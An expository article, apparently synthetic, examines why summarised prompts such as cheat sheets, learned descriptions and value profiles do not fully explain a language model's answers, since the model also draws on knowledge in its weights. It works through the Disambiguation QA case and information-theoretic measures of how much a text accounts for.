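# Interpretability limits of summarised prompts: when a model falls back on prior knowledge not stated in its instructions

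## How a written summary comes to stand for what a model does

A summarised prompt is a short text that condenses a larger set of examples or records and replaces them in the instructions to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers use such texts because they are cheap to run and people can read them. Researchers often also offer the text as an explanation of how the model behaves. But where the text leaves something open, or conflicts with what the model learned in training, the model may answer from its training instead, and someone who studies only the text won't find the reason for the answer.

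### Two sources of every answer

A language model learns from large amounts of text to produce an output from whatever text it receives. What it learns is stored in its weights, a very large collection of numbers that stay fixed once training ends. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that researchers know surprisingly little about how the weights hold any particular piece of information. They generally can't point to the numbers that encode it, as they could point to the ones and zeros that make up a text file. Some studies find where a fact is stored and others trace stages of its retrieval, but according to *From Parameters to Answers* (2026), this earlier work gives no unified account of how stored knowledge turns into an answer.

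The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers. It can include a question, instructions, documents, or demonstrations, which are example inputs paired with their correct answers. A model that receives five pairs such as "cat, cats" and then the word "dog" will usually write "dogs", even without an instruction to form plurals. This is in-context learning, in which the model does a task using material in the prompt, with no change to its weights.

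Call the new input x, the rest of the prompt T and the weights w. The model assigns each possible answer y a probability

P(y | T, x; w)

and, in the simplest setting, gives the answer with the highest one. Papers on prompting usually leave out the w, since it stays the same throughout an experiment. That is a sensible shorthand, but it hides one of the two things every answer depends on. Five regular plurals are enough to pick out the task. They contain nothing about "life" becoming "lives", and that has to come from the weights.

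### From examples to readable instructions

A long list of demonstrations is hard to read, and it is hard to tell which examples matter or how. In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model could describe the pattern in words instead. They showed it five demonstrations and said that a friend had been given an instruction and the five inputs, and had written the outputs. The model then had to complete a sentence beginning "The instruction was". The 24 tasks ranged from extracting the first letter of a word to rating how similar two sentences are.

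Honovich and colleagues scored each instruction by giving it to a model with a fresh input and no demonstrations, then counting how often the model answered correctly. OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model averaged 43.6 with instructions it had written itself and 66.4 with instructions written by people. The original GPT-3 averaged 6.5. Those scores are now dated, but the researchers also made a proposal that has lasted. They suggested searching for the sentence that best describes a dataset instead of converting the dataset into numerical parameters, and named interpretability as an advantage.

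*Verbalized Machine Learning* (Xiao, Bamler and colleagues, 2024) describes a training procedure in which the learned parameters are text. Ordinary machine learning treats a model as a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is a list of numbers that training adjusts. In this procedure, f is a language model with frozen weights, and θ is a description in its prompt. A learner model uses the current description to predict answers for a batch of data. An optimizer model then receives the inputs, the predictions, the correct answers and the current description, and writes a better description for the next round.

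In their simplest experiment, Xiao and colleagues drew 100 data points from the line y = 3x + 4, with some noise. The first description stated only that the task was to predict one real number from another. After one step the optimizer had proposed a linear relationship, and by step 15 the description contained the equation y = 3.34x + 3.28. In a harder experiment with chest X-rays, the learned description listed features of pneumonia. Xiao and colleagues called models of this kind "fully interpretable" and argued that medical professionals could validate them by reading their descriptions.

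Later papers make similar claims. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025) make one about the page of notes that a model writes from many demonstrations. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) have a model keep a growing playbook of lessons from its own attempts at a task. One advantage they give for changing text instead of weights is that users and developers can interpret the text. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) learn a rulebook in plain English from labelled documents and present it as a "global explanation" of their classifier.

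### The argument from readability

The reasoning behind these claims, which seldom appears in full, goes roughly like this:

1. The text is all that anyone added to the model.
2. People can read the text.
3. Therefore, reading the text tells us why the model answers as it does.

The first two statements are close enough to true. The conclusion doesn't follow from them, and one can see why without any computers.

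Suppose a school asks a teacher with twenty years' experience to mark essays about a novel out of ten. The teacher's only instructions are a short grading guide, with credit for a clear argument, evidence from the book and correct spelling. One essay gets four marks, and when the pupil's parents ask why, the school gives them the whole guide. They see that the essay has a clear argument, quotations and good spelling. The teacher took marks off because two thirds of the essay retells the plot, which this teacher has penalised for twenty years. Nobody included this in the guide because nobody thought it necessary, so the parents can't learn the reason from it.

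A teacher's marks come from the grading guide and the teacher together. If the marks would have been different without the guide, the guide explains that difference, but not the marks as a whole. Likewise, "the text is all we added" describes what changed between two runs of a model. Explaining why the model answers as it does means accounting for everything that went into the answer. Developers also write grading guides for language models that judge the output of other models, and *PReMISE* (2026) studies the grader and guide as a pair. It counts the same grader with two different guides as two different evaluators, since people use the grader with its guide, "not the rubric text alone".

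An explanation can leave things out if the listener can fill them in correctly. "I switched it on" is a good answer to why the kettle boiled, even though it leaves out thermodynamics. A defender of readable prompts could argue that a model's weights are similar background. But a person reading a prompt fills in the background with human common sense and guesses about what the model knows, and can't tell from the text when those guesses are wrong.

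### Silent, ignored, misread

The guess can go wrong in three ways, and they call for different repairs.

The text may leave out whatever decides the answer, as the guide left out plot summary. In a numerical example, Xiao and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, descriptions of a line, ranging from vague to exact. When told only that the task was regression, the model tended to predict points on a line with a slope of about 1. The slope was again about 1 when the description was "Output = b + a * Input", with no values for a and b. That formula shows that the relationship is linear but doesn't give the slope, which the model supplied.

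Honovich and colleagues found that GPT-3 often failed to write an instruction for turning active sentences into passive ones and produced "The friend wrote the following output:" instead. When they used that fragment as the instruction, the model that received it often rephrased the input in the passive. GPT-3's irrelevant texts scored higher on this task than InstructGPT's instructions, even though nearly all of InstructGPT's dealt with the order of subject and object.

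Working prompts also commonly leave requirements out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice, describing products) and wrote prompts that each contained half of the requirements for a task. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an omitted requirement more than 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather. So developers often get the behaviour they want without specifying it, but the reason for that behaviour is not in the prompt. The behaviour is also less stable, since a model update was almost twice as likely to cause a drop of more than 20% on an omitted requirement as on one in the prompt.

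Condensing a text creates gaps. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, a model cut its accumulated notes from 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 122 in a single rewrite. Its accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1, which was lower than the 63.7 it had scored with no notes.

A text can also cover the point without affecting what the model does. For the plural task, InstructGPT's instruction was often to add an "s" to the end of each word. Following it would turn "life" into "lifes", but the model wrote "lives". It seems to have recognised the task and fallen back on its knowledge of English. Xiao and colleagues class it as hallucination when the learner doesn't follow its description, and they take hallucination to be a low-probability event by definition. That may fit slips of arithmetic, but it fits "lives" badly, because Honovich and colleagues report that the model often ignored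 the instruction in this way, and each time it wrote the correct plural instead.

The problem is harder to notice when the output matches the prompt but the prompt's text didn't cause the match. Yang and colleagues found that models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from real developers' prompts even when the prompt left them out. Anyone who sees such a requirement in a prompt, and then sees output that meets it, will naturally assume that the requirement caused the output. Someone has to remove the requirement and run the model again to check this, because reading the prompt and the output can't show whether the requirement had any effect.

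Finally, the model may use the text but misread it. When InstructGPT was asked to describe the task of giving a word's opposite, it wrote "Reverse the input" in 60% of cases. That is passable as a note to oneself for someone who already has reversal of meaning in mind. But when the model was given this instruction and a new word, it reversed the letters. The same model wrote and read the instruction, so shared weights don't guarantee a shared interpretation. Unlike the "s" that made no difference, this instruction did determine the output, but a person who took it to be about meaning would still have predicted the wrong answer.

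### Faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy

Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it describes what determines the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Both properties differ from accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility so that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right.

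Summarised prompts make it easy to confuse all three, because they are fluent, describe the task and usually come with a good test score. Xiao and colleagues argue that a description that works well across the data is unlikely to rest on hallucination. A good score is decent evidence that the description suits the task, but much weaker evidence of which parts the model uses. In one of their own experiments, on telling handwritten 4s from 9s, the learned text reached 97% accuracy while containing a rule for the digit 2, which was not in the data. In the plural task, accuracy and faithfulness conflicted, because the model got "lives" right by departing from its instruction.

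Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use correct answers, since an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. They also exclude human ratings of explanations, because people who could see how the model reasons wouldn't need the explanation. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other, and this applies to a text that someone calls interpretable because it is in English.

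By that standard, Zhou and colleagues have weaker evidence for their rulebook than the term "global explanation" suggests. Their score for explanation quality compares the model's written reasoning with evidence for the correct label, such as the relevant passages of a contract, so it rewards reasons that a person would accept. The final classifier also no longer has the rulebook in its prompt. It is a smaller model trained first on a larger model's rulebook-guided answers and then with rewards for correct labels. Zhou and colleagues report that it still adheres to the rules. But when they left the rulebook out of the whole process, the classifier's macro-F1 (which averages performance over the classes and has a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.851 to 0.846 on contracts and from 0.825 to 0.817 on peer reviews, though it fell from 0.652 to 0.607 on hospital readmissions. Since the classifier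 could do nearly as well without the rules on the first two datasets, it is unclear how much of its behaviour they explain.

These differences between tasks are a reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend. They expect that no explanation will be strictly faithful everywhere, and propose asking for which models, tasks and inputs it is faithful enough to use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and the indirect tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

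## A worked case: the cheat sheet that left out common sense

The cheat-sheet method is a useful case for studying how a readable prompt can mislead, because Honda and colleagues published nearly everything needed to trace one example: the request that produced the sheet, the sheet itself, its scores, and an edit they made when it failed. They also describe a kind of failure that nobody could diagnose by reading a sheet. They present their example as a success for readability, but it may be closer to that kind of failure than it looks.

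### From 150 examples to one sheet

The method is meant to save money. A prompt with a hundred or more demonstrations often works better than one with a handful, but the model has to process all of them for every new question. Honda and colleagues have the model summarise the demonstrations once and then use the summary instead.

They start by adding explanations to the demonstrations. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 receives three examples with human-written explanations, followed by one of the demonstrations, and explains that demonstration's answer. Because the model already has the answer, one attempt is enough, but the explanation is a justification after the fact, and the model might not have reached the answer that way by itself.

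The model receives all the explained demonstrations in one request. It has to identify the ones it finds hardest and write a cheat sheet, S, for a test in which it won't see the examples. It then answers each new question using the sheet and two of the demonstrations, included to show the format.

With n ordinary demonstrations D_n, the model's answer y* to a question x_test is

y* = argmax P(y | D_n, x_test)

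That is, the model gives the most probable answer, given the demonstrations and the question. With a cheat sheet, the formula becomes

y* = argmax P(y | S, D̂_2, x_test)

where D̂_2 stands for the two explained demonstrations. Only the material after the bar has changed. But the weights, which the notation again omits, now matter twice, since the model uses them to write S and again to read it.

### A good average and one bad task

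Honda and colleagues tested the method on tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) describes as 23 tasks that challenged the best models of 2022. Honda's team kept the eight tasks on which the full set of demonstrations beat a set of only eight by more than one percentage point, and dropped some mathematics and science tests that didn't meet this condition. Seven of the tasks had 150 demonstrations and 100 test questions each. The eighth had less data, with 100 demonstrations and 87 test questions.

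| Prompt | Average accuracy, eight tasks | Average input tokens | Accuracy on Disambiguation QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 demonstrations | 87.1 | 2,334 | 87.0 |
| All 150 (or 100) demonstrations | 91.0 | 42,461 | 95.3 |
| Cheat sheet | 90.0 | 2,036 | 87.0 |

The sheet kept about three quarters of the benefit of the extra demonstrations while using a twentieth of the input. It also did slightly better than looking up the eight most similar demonstrations for each question, which scored between 86.9 and 89.1 depending on the measure of similarity. On one task, the input for the whole test cost 6.5 cents with the sheet and $1.20 with 150 demonstrations.

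In Honda and colleagues' figures, nearly all of the one-point gap in the averages between the cheat sheet and the full demonstrations comes from Disambiguation QA. Going from 8 demonstrations to 150 raised accuracy on that task by 8.3 points, but using the sheet gave none of that gain. On the other seven tasks, the sheet and the full demonstrations both averaged about 90.4. The sheet also did worse than the full demonstrations on Disambiguation QA when the model answered three times and took a majority vote (89.0 against 96.0), and when the demonstrations had no explanations (81.7 against 84.3).

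### The director's office

In Disambiguation QA, the model reads a sentence containing a pronoun and decides which of two people it refers to, or answers "ambiguous". Honda and colleagues found that the model often used common sense to choose a person when the correct answer was "ambiguous". In their example, a sentence mentions a meeting with a director at "their office". The model took this to mean the director's office, because people are more likely to meet a director there than at their own office.

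The sheet has an entry for exactly this kind of sentence. If either person could own the office, the entry recommends "ambiguous". If only one is plausible, it recommends that person, and the example it gives is "meeting a director at the director's office". Elsewhere, the sheet advises using real-world logic, since a mechanic phones a customer about the customer's car and not the mechanic's own. It ends with a checklist for choosing "ambiguous":

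- both readings are grammatically possible
- both are logically possible
- "No context or world knowledge tips the scale"

The first two conditions are about whether each reading is possible, while the third is about whether one is more likely. A meeting with a director at the other person's office is possible but a bit less likely, so it meets the first two conditions and fails the third. A worked solution for another sentence from this task, in *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), requires only that the pronoun could refer to either person for it to be ambiguous.

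Honda and colleagues deleted the third condition and added a line telling the model to consider only the information provided and ignore world knowledge and common sense. Accuracy rose from 87.0 to 89.7, and they present this as a practical advantage of a prompt that people can read.

### How much the edit proves

The 2.7-point rise is larger than chance variation between runs. When Honda and colleagues repeated the same set-up three times, the sheet's scores on this task had a standard deviation of 1.00. But the test had 100 questions, so the edit added only two or three correct answers per run. Rewording the request for the sheet, without mentioning common sense, gave scores from 84.7 to 88.0.

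They probably also tested the edit on the questions that had prompted it. The task has 250 questions, and the 150 demonstrations and 100 test questions use all of them. The paper doesn't mention a separate set for trying out changes. The problem is limited because the added line is general and doesn't mention offices or directors, but 89.7 may be somewhat too high.

The cause of the errors is harder to infer from the edit. Honda and colleagues deleted one line and added another at the same time, so either change alone could account for the whole effect. The model also scored 87.0 with eight demonstrations and no sheet. It may have been relying on common sense there too, in which case the line about world knowledge described something the model already did. Honda and colleagues don't report which errors it made with eight demonstrations, and they didn't test the two changes separately. Their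 diagnosis is plausible, but it would have seemed just as plausible to someone reading the sheet if the deleted line had made no difference.

The edit also left a contradiction. The marked changes don't affect the advice to use real-world logic or the example of the director's office, so the edited sheet recommends common sense in some places and forbids it in another. The model did better with this version, but a reader has to guess which instruction the model will follow for a given sentence.

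A complete ban on common sense doesn't fit the task either. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reproduces the task description, which allows for pronouns whose meaning can be "implicitly deduced". *Chain of Code* (2023) includes one of the task's sentences, in which a homeowner asks an inspector whether "the house they had purchased" is structurally sound. The grammar allows either of them to be the buyer. We choose the homeowner because we know why people hire inspectors, but a model that strictly obeyed the ban would have to answer "ambiguous". Since accuracy went up, the model either didn't obey strictly or gained more on the ambiguous sentences than it lost on the others.

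The task seems to require a finer rule that uses common sense to exclude a reading that makes no sense, but not to choose between two that do. The edited sheet lacks that rule. It also scored 5.6 points below the full demonstrations, so about two thirds of the original loss remained.

### When there is nothing to find

In the director example, a person reading the sheet could at least find a suspicious line. At the end of their paper, Honda and colleagues acknowledge a limitation in cases without such a line. If a sheet is oversimplified and the model falls back on prior knowledge that the sheet doesn't cover, the failure can be hard to understand from the sheet alone.

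If the original checklist had contained only the two conditions about possibility, and the sheet had not mentioned world knowledge, the model might still have chosen the director. Someone comparing this answer with the sheet would see that the rules pointed to "ambiguous" and that the model hadn't followed them. They would know something was missing but have no way to work out what it was.

The method makes gaps like this likely, because the request for the sheet includes the instruction "Exclude any content that is easy for you". This is a sensible way to save tokens, since the model that writes the sheet will also read it and doesn't need notes on what it already knows. But the sheet then contains roughly what the task requires minus whatever the model considers easy, and nothing shows a human reader where content was left out.

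Even a clearly worded rule can depend on E. The sheet for a film-recommendation task includes the advice that a title you don't recognise is probably not the answer. Which titles GPT-4.1 recognises depends on its training, and a person applying the rule would use their own memory of films instead. The sheet for Causal Judgement, a task about how people assign blame and intention, has a rule that a foreseen side effect counts as intentional if it is harmful but not if it is helpful. In one of its examples, a hunter knows that a gunshot will scare an eagle, and the answer is that the hunter did not scare it intentionally, presumably because scaring an eagle doesn't count as harm. The sheet provides no test for harm, so the model has to judge what is harmful in each new story.

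These omissions don't necessarily lower the score. The Causal Judgement sheet scored 70.9, slightly above the 69.0 for the full set of demonstrations, so a developer who checks only accuracy won't notice the omissions.

The model also has to guess what it would find easy, because each example comes with its answer and an explanation, and the model doesn't attempt it first. It writes a line about each point it judges to be difficult, so if it wrongly judges a point to be easy, it leaves it off the sheet and still has the mistaken assumption when it answers. Common sense seems especially likely to be left out this way, since people also leave out what they think is obvious.

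### Are rules against common sense hard to write?

Honda and colleagues speculate that the method fails on Disambiguation QA because rules meant to override common sense are particularly hard for language models to infer from examples. They think this is probably because training on large amounts of text strongly reinforces common sense.

GPT-4.1 scored 95.3 with all 150 demonstrations, so it could act on whatever they conveyed about ambiguity. The problem therefore arose either when the model put this into words for the cheat sheet or when it later tried to follow the cheat sheet.

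Other researchers have studied the conflict between examples and prior knowledge by reversing labels, for instance by marking positive reviews "negative" and negative ones "positive" in every demonstration. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reported that large models could follow reversed labels while small ones mostly didn't. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models did better than chance on reversed labels but stayed much less certain than on normal ones, even with as many examples as the prompt could hold. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed substantially more examples to reverse the labels on financial news than to take on a persona.

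The evidence on small models in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) is weaker than it first appears. The paper reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but the rate could not have been anything else, because an answer counts only if it matches both the true label and the reversed one. The more useful result is that answers matched the reversed labels about 52% of the time on two sets of film reviews, which is close to chance with two possible labels.

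So prior knowledge makes some patterns harder to learn from examples, which supports a mild version of the conjecture. But these experiments measured the models' answers, and the conjecture has to explain a failure in a written rule.

*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested both. Models read accounts of earlier quests in a text adventure and had to work out a hidden rule, such as which weapon defeats a guardian of a given class and role. People outperformed the best model by 13% on completing quests efficiently and by 30% on stating the rule. Replacing meaningful names with invented words made very little difference. The comparison involved only seven people, and some of the models were smaller versions such as GPT-5.4-mini, so the exact gaps aren't reliable. But it seems that models can struggle to state a rule even when common sense doesn't interfere.

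Another, more mundane explanation is that nobody checked the draft. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) gave models three items, such as three vertebrates, and asked them to find a broader hidden category, such as animals, by proposing more items and hearing whether they fitted. Models that mostly proposed items consistent with their current guess succeeded less often than models that tried to refute it, with a rank correlation of −0.78 across 12 models. Stronger models may simply be better at both trying to refute their guesses and finding the category. Still, in this game, a model that only proposes items consistent with its guess can't discover that the guess is too narrow.

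The cheat-sheet method uses the model's first draft without checking it. A check would take fairly little work, because the model could apply the sheet's rules to the 150 demonstrations, whose answers it already has. A single demonstration with a director's meeting marked "ambiguous" would have exposed the bad example in the sheet. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha, 2026) describes a system that includes a check of this kind when it looks for patterns in ecological data. The system tests each proposed pattern on one part of the data and then once on a held-out part. On the paper's new benchmark, 72.7% of the proposals passed, so without this check more than a quarter of the patterns the system reported would have been wrong or unsupported.

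The conjecture may well be right, but an untested first draft that set the wrong threshold for "ambiguous" would be enough on its own to explain the failure on Disambiguation QA.

### Are such rules rare in practice?

Honda and colleagues expect the practical risk to be limited, because few tasks outside benchmarks require ignoring common sense. Taken literally, that is probably true, since few employers tell their staff to disregard common sense.

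Models more often need to ignore knowledge of other kinds. A model that plays a character in a story, for example, has to leave out whatever the character couldn't know. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) found that open-weight models gave characters such knowledge, most of them while correctly stating what the character could perceive. Most proprietary models avoided this mistake, although two avoided it in one input format and not in another. The reliable solution was to decide outside the model what each character could access, and to give the model only that. This works when the forbidden knowledge is in the prompt, but the writer of a prompt can't withhold common sense, because it is in the model's weights.

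Ordinary workplaces also have many conventions that common sense doesn't settle. 岩田, 佐藤 and colleagues (2026), in *カスタマーサポート問い合わせに対するLLM自動タグ付与の実現可能性の検討*, applied the cheat-sheet method to real customer-support emails at CyberAgent, the company where Honda and colleagues work. Staff had given each email one of 116 tags. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a sheet from 404 tagged emails and used it to tag 463 others, and its tags matched the staff's on 52.9% of them. Merging similar tags to leave 67 didn't improve the match rate, which was 50.3%.

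The researchers concluded that the tags mixed different points of view. Some named the customer's problem, such as being unable to log in, and others named what the customer wanted, such as a new password. When an email fit both, the correct tag depended only on the staff's habits. The model's common sense wasn't wrong about these emails, but the model couldn't use it to predict which of two sensible tags the staff would pick. When the researchers divided the tags into five groups by point of view and tested each group separately, agreement ranged from 65.0% to 89.7%, though having fewer tags to choose from would also have helped.

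They said they used a cheat sheet partly so that support staff who aren't engineers could read it and work out why the system had chosen a wrong tag. But their own explanation came from regrouping the tags and running the model again, and they don't report finding it in the sheet. They also didn't run the model without the sheet, so we can't tell from their results how many of the 218 disagreements came from the sheet's rules and how many from the model's own reading of the emails.

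## Measuring how much of an answer the text accounts for

To tell which of the 218 disagreements at CyberAgent came from the sheet and which from the model, the researchers would first have needed to run the model without the sheet. They would also have needed to decide what to count, because a text can greatly improve a model's answers while containing very little of what determines them.

Suppose a model receives the instruction "Name the capital of the country", followed by the names of 195 countries, and gets every capital right. The six-word instruction is accurate, in the sense that the model's answers under it are correct. It is also useful, because a model that received only the word "France" might have written a paragraph of French history. But the instruction doesn't state any of the capitals, so someone who had never learned any geography could predict from it only that each answer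 would be the name of a city.

The answer depends on the text S, the input x and the weights. If only one answer fits S and x, anyone who can read them can work it out, but if several fit, the weights determine which one the model gives. For the input "France", only one answer fits "Write the country's name backwards", but about 195 capitals fit "Name the capital". Picking one of 195 equally likely answers takes log₂ 195, or about 7.6, bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), all of which come from the weights. A model could score 100% with either instruction, so the score can't be used to tell which kind of instruction it received.

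### Short texts need well-informed readers

Information theory helps to explain why good prompts so often resemble the one about capitals. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines the length of a description relative to a decoder D, the procedure that turns a message z back into the thing described:

L_D(x) = the length of the shortest z for which D(z) = x

The length of the shortest message may depend on the decoder. *Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory* (2023) describes a case in which the sender and receiver have collected the same background facts, so the sender only has to pick out one of the possibilities those facts leave open. Choosing among 1,000 possibilities takes about 10 bits, but if the shared facts rule out all but eight, three bits are enough.

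A language model decodes a summarised prompt, so the prompt can leave out what the model already knows. The shortest prompt that gets a model to name the world's capitals correctly is a few words long, while a person who knows no geography would need a text that lists all 195 cities. The difference in length roughly measures what that person would be missing if they read the short prompt.

A common principle for choosing between models of a dataset favours texts with this kind of gap. In the form that *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) sets out, the best model M of some data D is the one with the smallest total

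L(M) + L(D | M)

The first term is the length of the rule, and the second is the length of the data once the receiver has the rule. If the rule is a prompt, its length doesn't include the weights, since the receiver already has them. A sentence that repeats what the weights supply lengthens the first term without shortening the second, so by this standard it should be cut. Honda and colleagues arrived at the same policy when they told the model to exclude whatever it found easy, though they leave to others the theory of how far demonstrations can be compressed.

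Human speakers also leave out what they expect a listener to know, but they can't be sure what that is. Juba, Kalai and colleagues point out in *Compression without a common prior* that information theory generally assumes the sender and receiver have the same expectations about which messages are likely. They think this partly explains why natural language looks so unlike computer compression. Braverman and Juba (2018), in *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding*, study how much longer messages have to be when the sender is uncertain about the receiver's expectations. A model that writes a cheat sheet for itself doesn't allow for this uncertainty. A person who later reads the sheet to find out why the model made a mistake is reading a message written for the model, whose expectations they may not share.

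### Usable information

A text's length doesn't show how much it helps a particular reader. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By the classical measure, these contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but anyone else learns almost nothing from them.

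Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set of predictors, V. Each predictor f receives either some information a or nothing at all (∅), and gives every possible outcome y a probability. Its loss is −log of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a correct prediction made with certainty, 0.69 for a probability of one half, and 2.30 for a probability of one tenth. The best predictor in the set has an average loss of

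H_V(Y | A) = lowest average of −log f[a](y), with the information
H_V(Y | ∅) = lowest average of −log f[∅](y), without it

Usable information is the difference:

I_V(A → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | A)

By this measure, decrypting a message increases the information in it. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the classical theory that processing never adds information, since processing only makes existing information easier to use. So a summary can be more useful than the examples it summarises to a reader that handles long lists badly.

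Xu and colleagues require V to include the option of ignoring the input, so usable information is never negative on average. It can be negative for a single item, which, according to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), means the model would have done better to ignore the input.

A prompted model has an input x as well as a text, and can often work out a good deal from x by itself. The conditional form of the measure takes this into account:

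I_V(S → Y | X) = H_V(Y | ∅, X) − H_V(Y | S, X)

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes this quantity as the information usable beyond another variable, here the input. The first term already includes whatever the predictor can do with the input and its own knowledge, so that isn't credited to the text.

### Value profiles

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra et al., 2025) uses the conditional measure to estimate how much information survives when a model turns a person's ratings into a description of that person. The ratings concern questions on which people reasonably disagree, such as whether a conversation is toxic. A prompted language model, the encoder, reads some of a rater's past ratings and writes a value profile, a bulleted list of values and beliefs that the rater may hold. One profile includes "High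 tolerance for offensive language" and "Focus on intent over impact". A second model, the decoder, then predicts how the rater will judge new items.

The encoder had no extra training, but Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder, Google's Gemma 2 9B. They trained one version with profiles, one with the raters' raw examples and one with no information about the rater, and compared the three on raters who were not in the training data. They repeated this for five random divisions of the raters. These are the results with profiles by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest encoder:

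| Dataset | What raters judged | Ratings | Loss, no text | Loss, profile | Loss, examples | Information preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | US survey questions | 731,000 | 0.987 | 0.870 | 0.829 | 74% |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Hate speech | 37,000 | 0.569 | 0.509 | 0.489 | 76% |
| DICES | Toxicity | 65,000 | 0.668 | 0.594 | 0.563 | 71% |
| ValuePrism | Moral questions | 199,000 | 0.852 | 0.566 | 0.547 | 94% |
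| Habermas-Likert | UK opinion questions | 3,100 | 1.838 | 1.817 | 1.797 | 52% |
| Prism | Chatbot answers | 8,000 | 0.684 | 0.665 | 0.676 | 220% |

The last column is the usable information in the profiles divided by the usable information in the examples. It is above 70% for the four large datasets, on which Sorensen and colleagues base their conclusions. On Prism, the examples lowered the loss by only about 0.009, so a tiny change in either figure would change the percentage a lot. ValuePrism's "raters" are particular values, rights and duties instead of people, which may partly explain why short descriptions did so well there.

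Profiles from a weaker encoder could make predictions worse. On DICES, profiles by two smaller Gemma models gave −14% and −36%, meaning the decoder predicted better with no profile. An ideal predictor would have ignored these profiles, but a real decoder has to learn from limited data which texts to ignore, and this one evidently had not learned to ignore them.

### Why 71% preserved is not 71% explained

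Suppose the loss is 0.70 with no text, 0.60 with the profile and 0.56 with all the examples. The examples lower the loss by 0.14 and the profile by 0.10, so the profile preserves 0.10/0.14, or 71%, of the usable information.

The 71% figure is based on two reductions in loss that both start from 0.70, a level the decoder reached only after training. With three possible ratings, a predictor with no information gives each a probability of one third and has a loss of 1.10. Fine-tuning without any description of the raters lowers this to 0.70, because the decoder learns how people in general rate such items. The profile then lowers it to 0.60. Four fifths of the total improvement of 0.50 therefore came from prior knowledge or fine-tuning, neither of which is described in the profile, so reading the profile does not explain 71% of why the decoder predicts what it does.

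The real figures show a similar pattern. Sorensen and colleagues propose dividing the profile's usable information by the decoder's loss without the profile, which gives the share of uncertainty that the profile removes. This is 0.117/0.987, or 12%, for OpinionQA, 11% for both hate speech and toxicity, and 34% for ValuePrism. Some of the rest can't be predicted, because people aren't perfectly consistent. Still, on DICES the decoder predicted 71.8% of ratings correctly with no information about the rater and 75.7% with a profile.

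The decoder's weights also supply much of a profile's meaning. The decoder is fine-tuned on many profiles paired with their ratings, so it can learn what "tolerance for bluntness" tends to predict. In another experiment, Sorensen and colleagues sorted the raters into groups and assigned everyone in a group the same profile. On DICES, just two profiles preserved 60% of the usable information. A choice between two texts provides at most one bit about each rater. In principle, a decoder fine-tuned on this data could have done as well with the labels "A" and "B", since it could learn from the ratings how each group behaves.

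Sorensen and colleagues have separate evidence that the wording matters. For each item, they took 100 profiles, picked the two that led to the most different predictions, and asked Gemini to match each profile to its prediction. Gemini was right 80–96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. The decoder's predictions therefore tend to shift in the direction common sense suggests. But the test used only pairs chosen for their large differences, and a reader who can tell which of two predictions belongs to a profile might still be unable to predict a rating from the profile alone.

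The percentage can also understate how well a text explains the decoder's predictions. If almost everyone objects to insults, a profile that mentions this adds no usable information, even though it correctly describes what the decoder predicts. Because the losses compare the decoder's predictions with people's real ratings, a profile that leads the decoder to a mistake loses credit for that item, even if it explains the mistake perfectly.

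### Three tests and three answers

An explanation of a model's behaviour must account for its outputs, whether right or wrong. There are three ways to test whether a text does this. M(S, x) denotes the model's output on input x when it is given the text S.

- **Removal:** run the model without the text and count how often M(∅, x) differs from M(S, x).
- **Scrambling:** replace the text with S*, which has the same length and layout but shuffled or wrong content, and count how often M(S*, x) differs from M(S, x).
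- **Prediction:** give the text and the inputs to an outsider h, who can't run the model, and count how often h(S, x) equals M(S, x).

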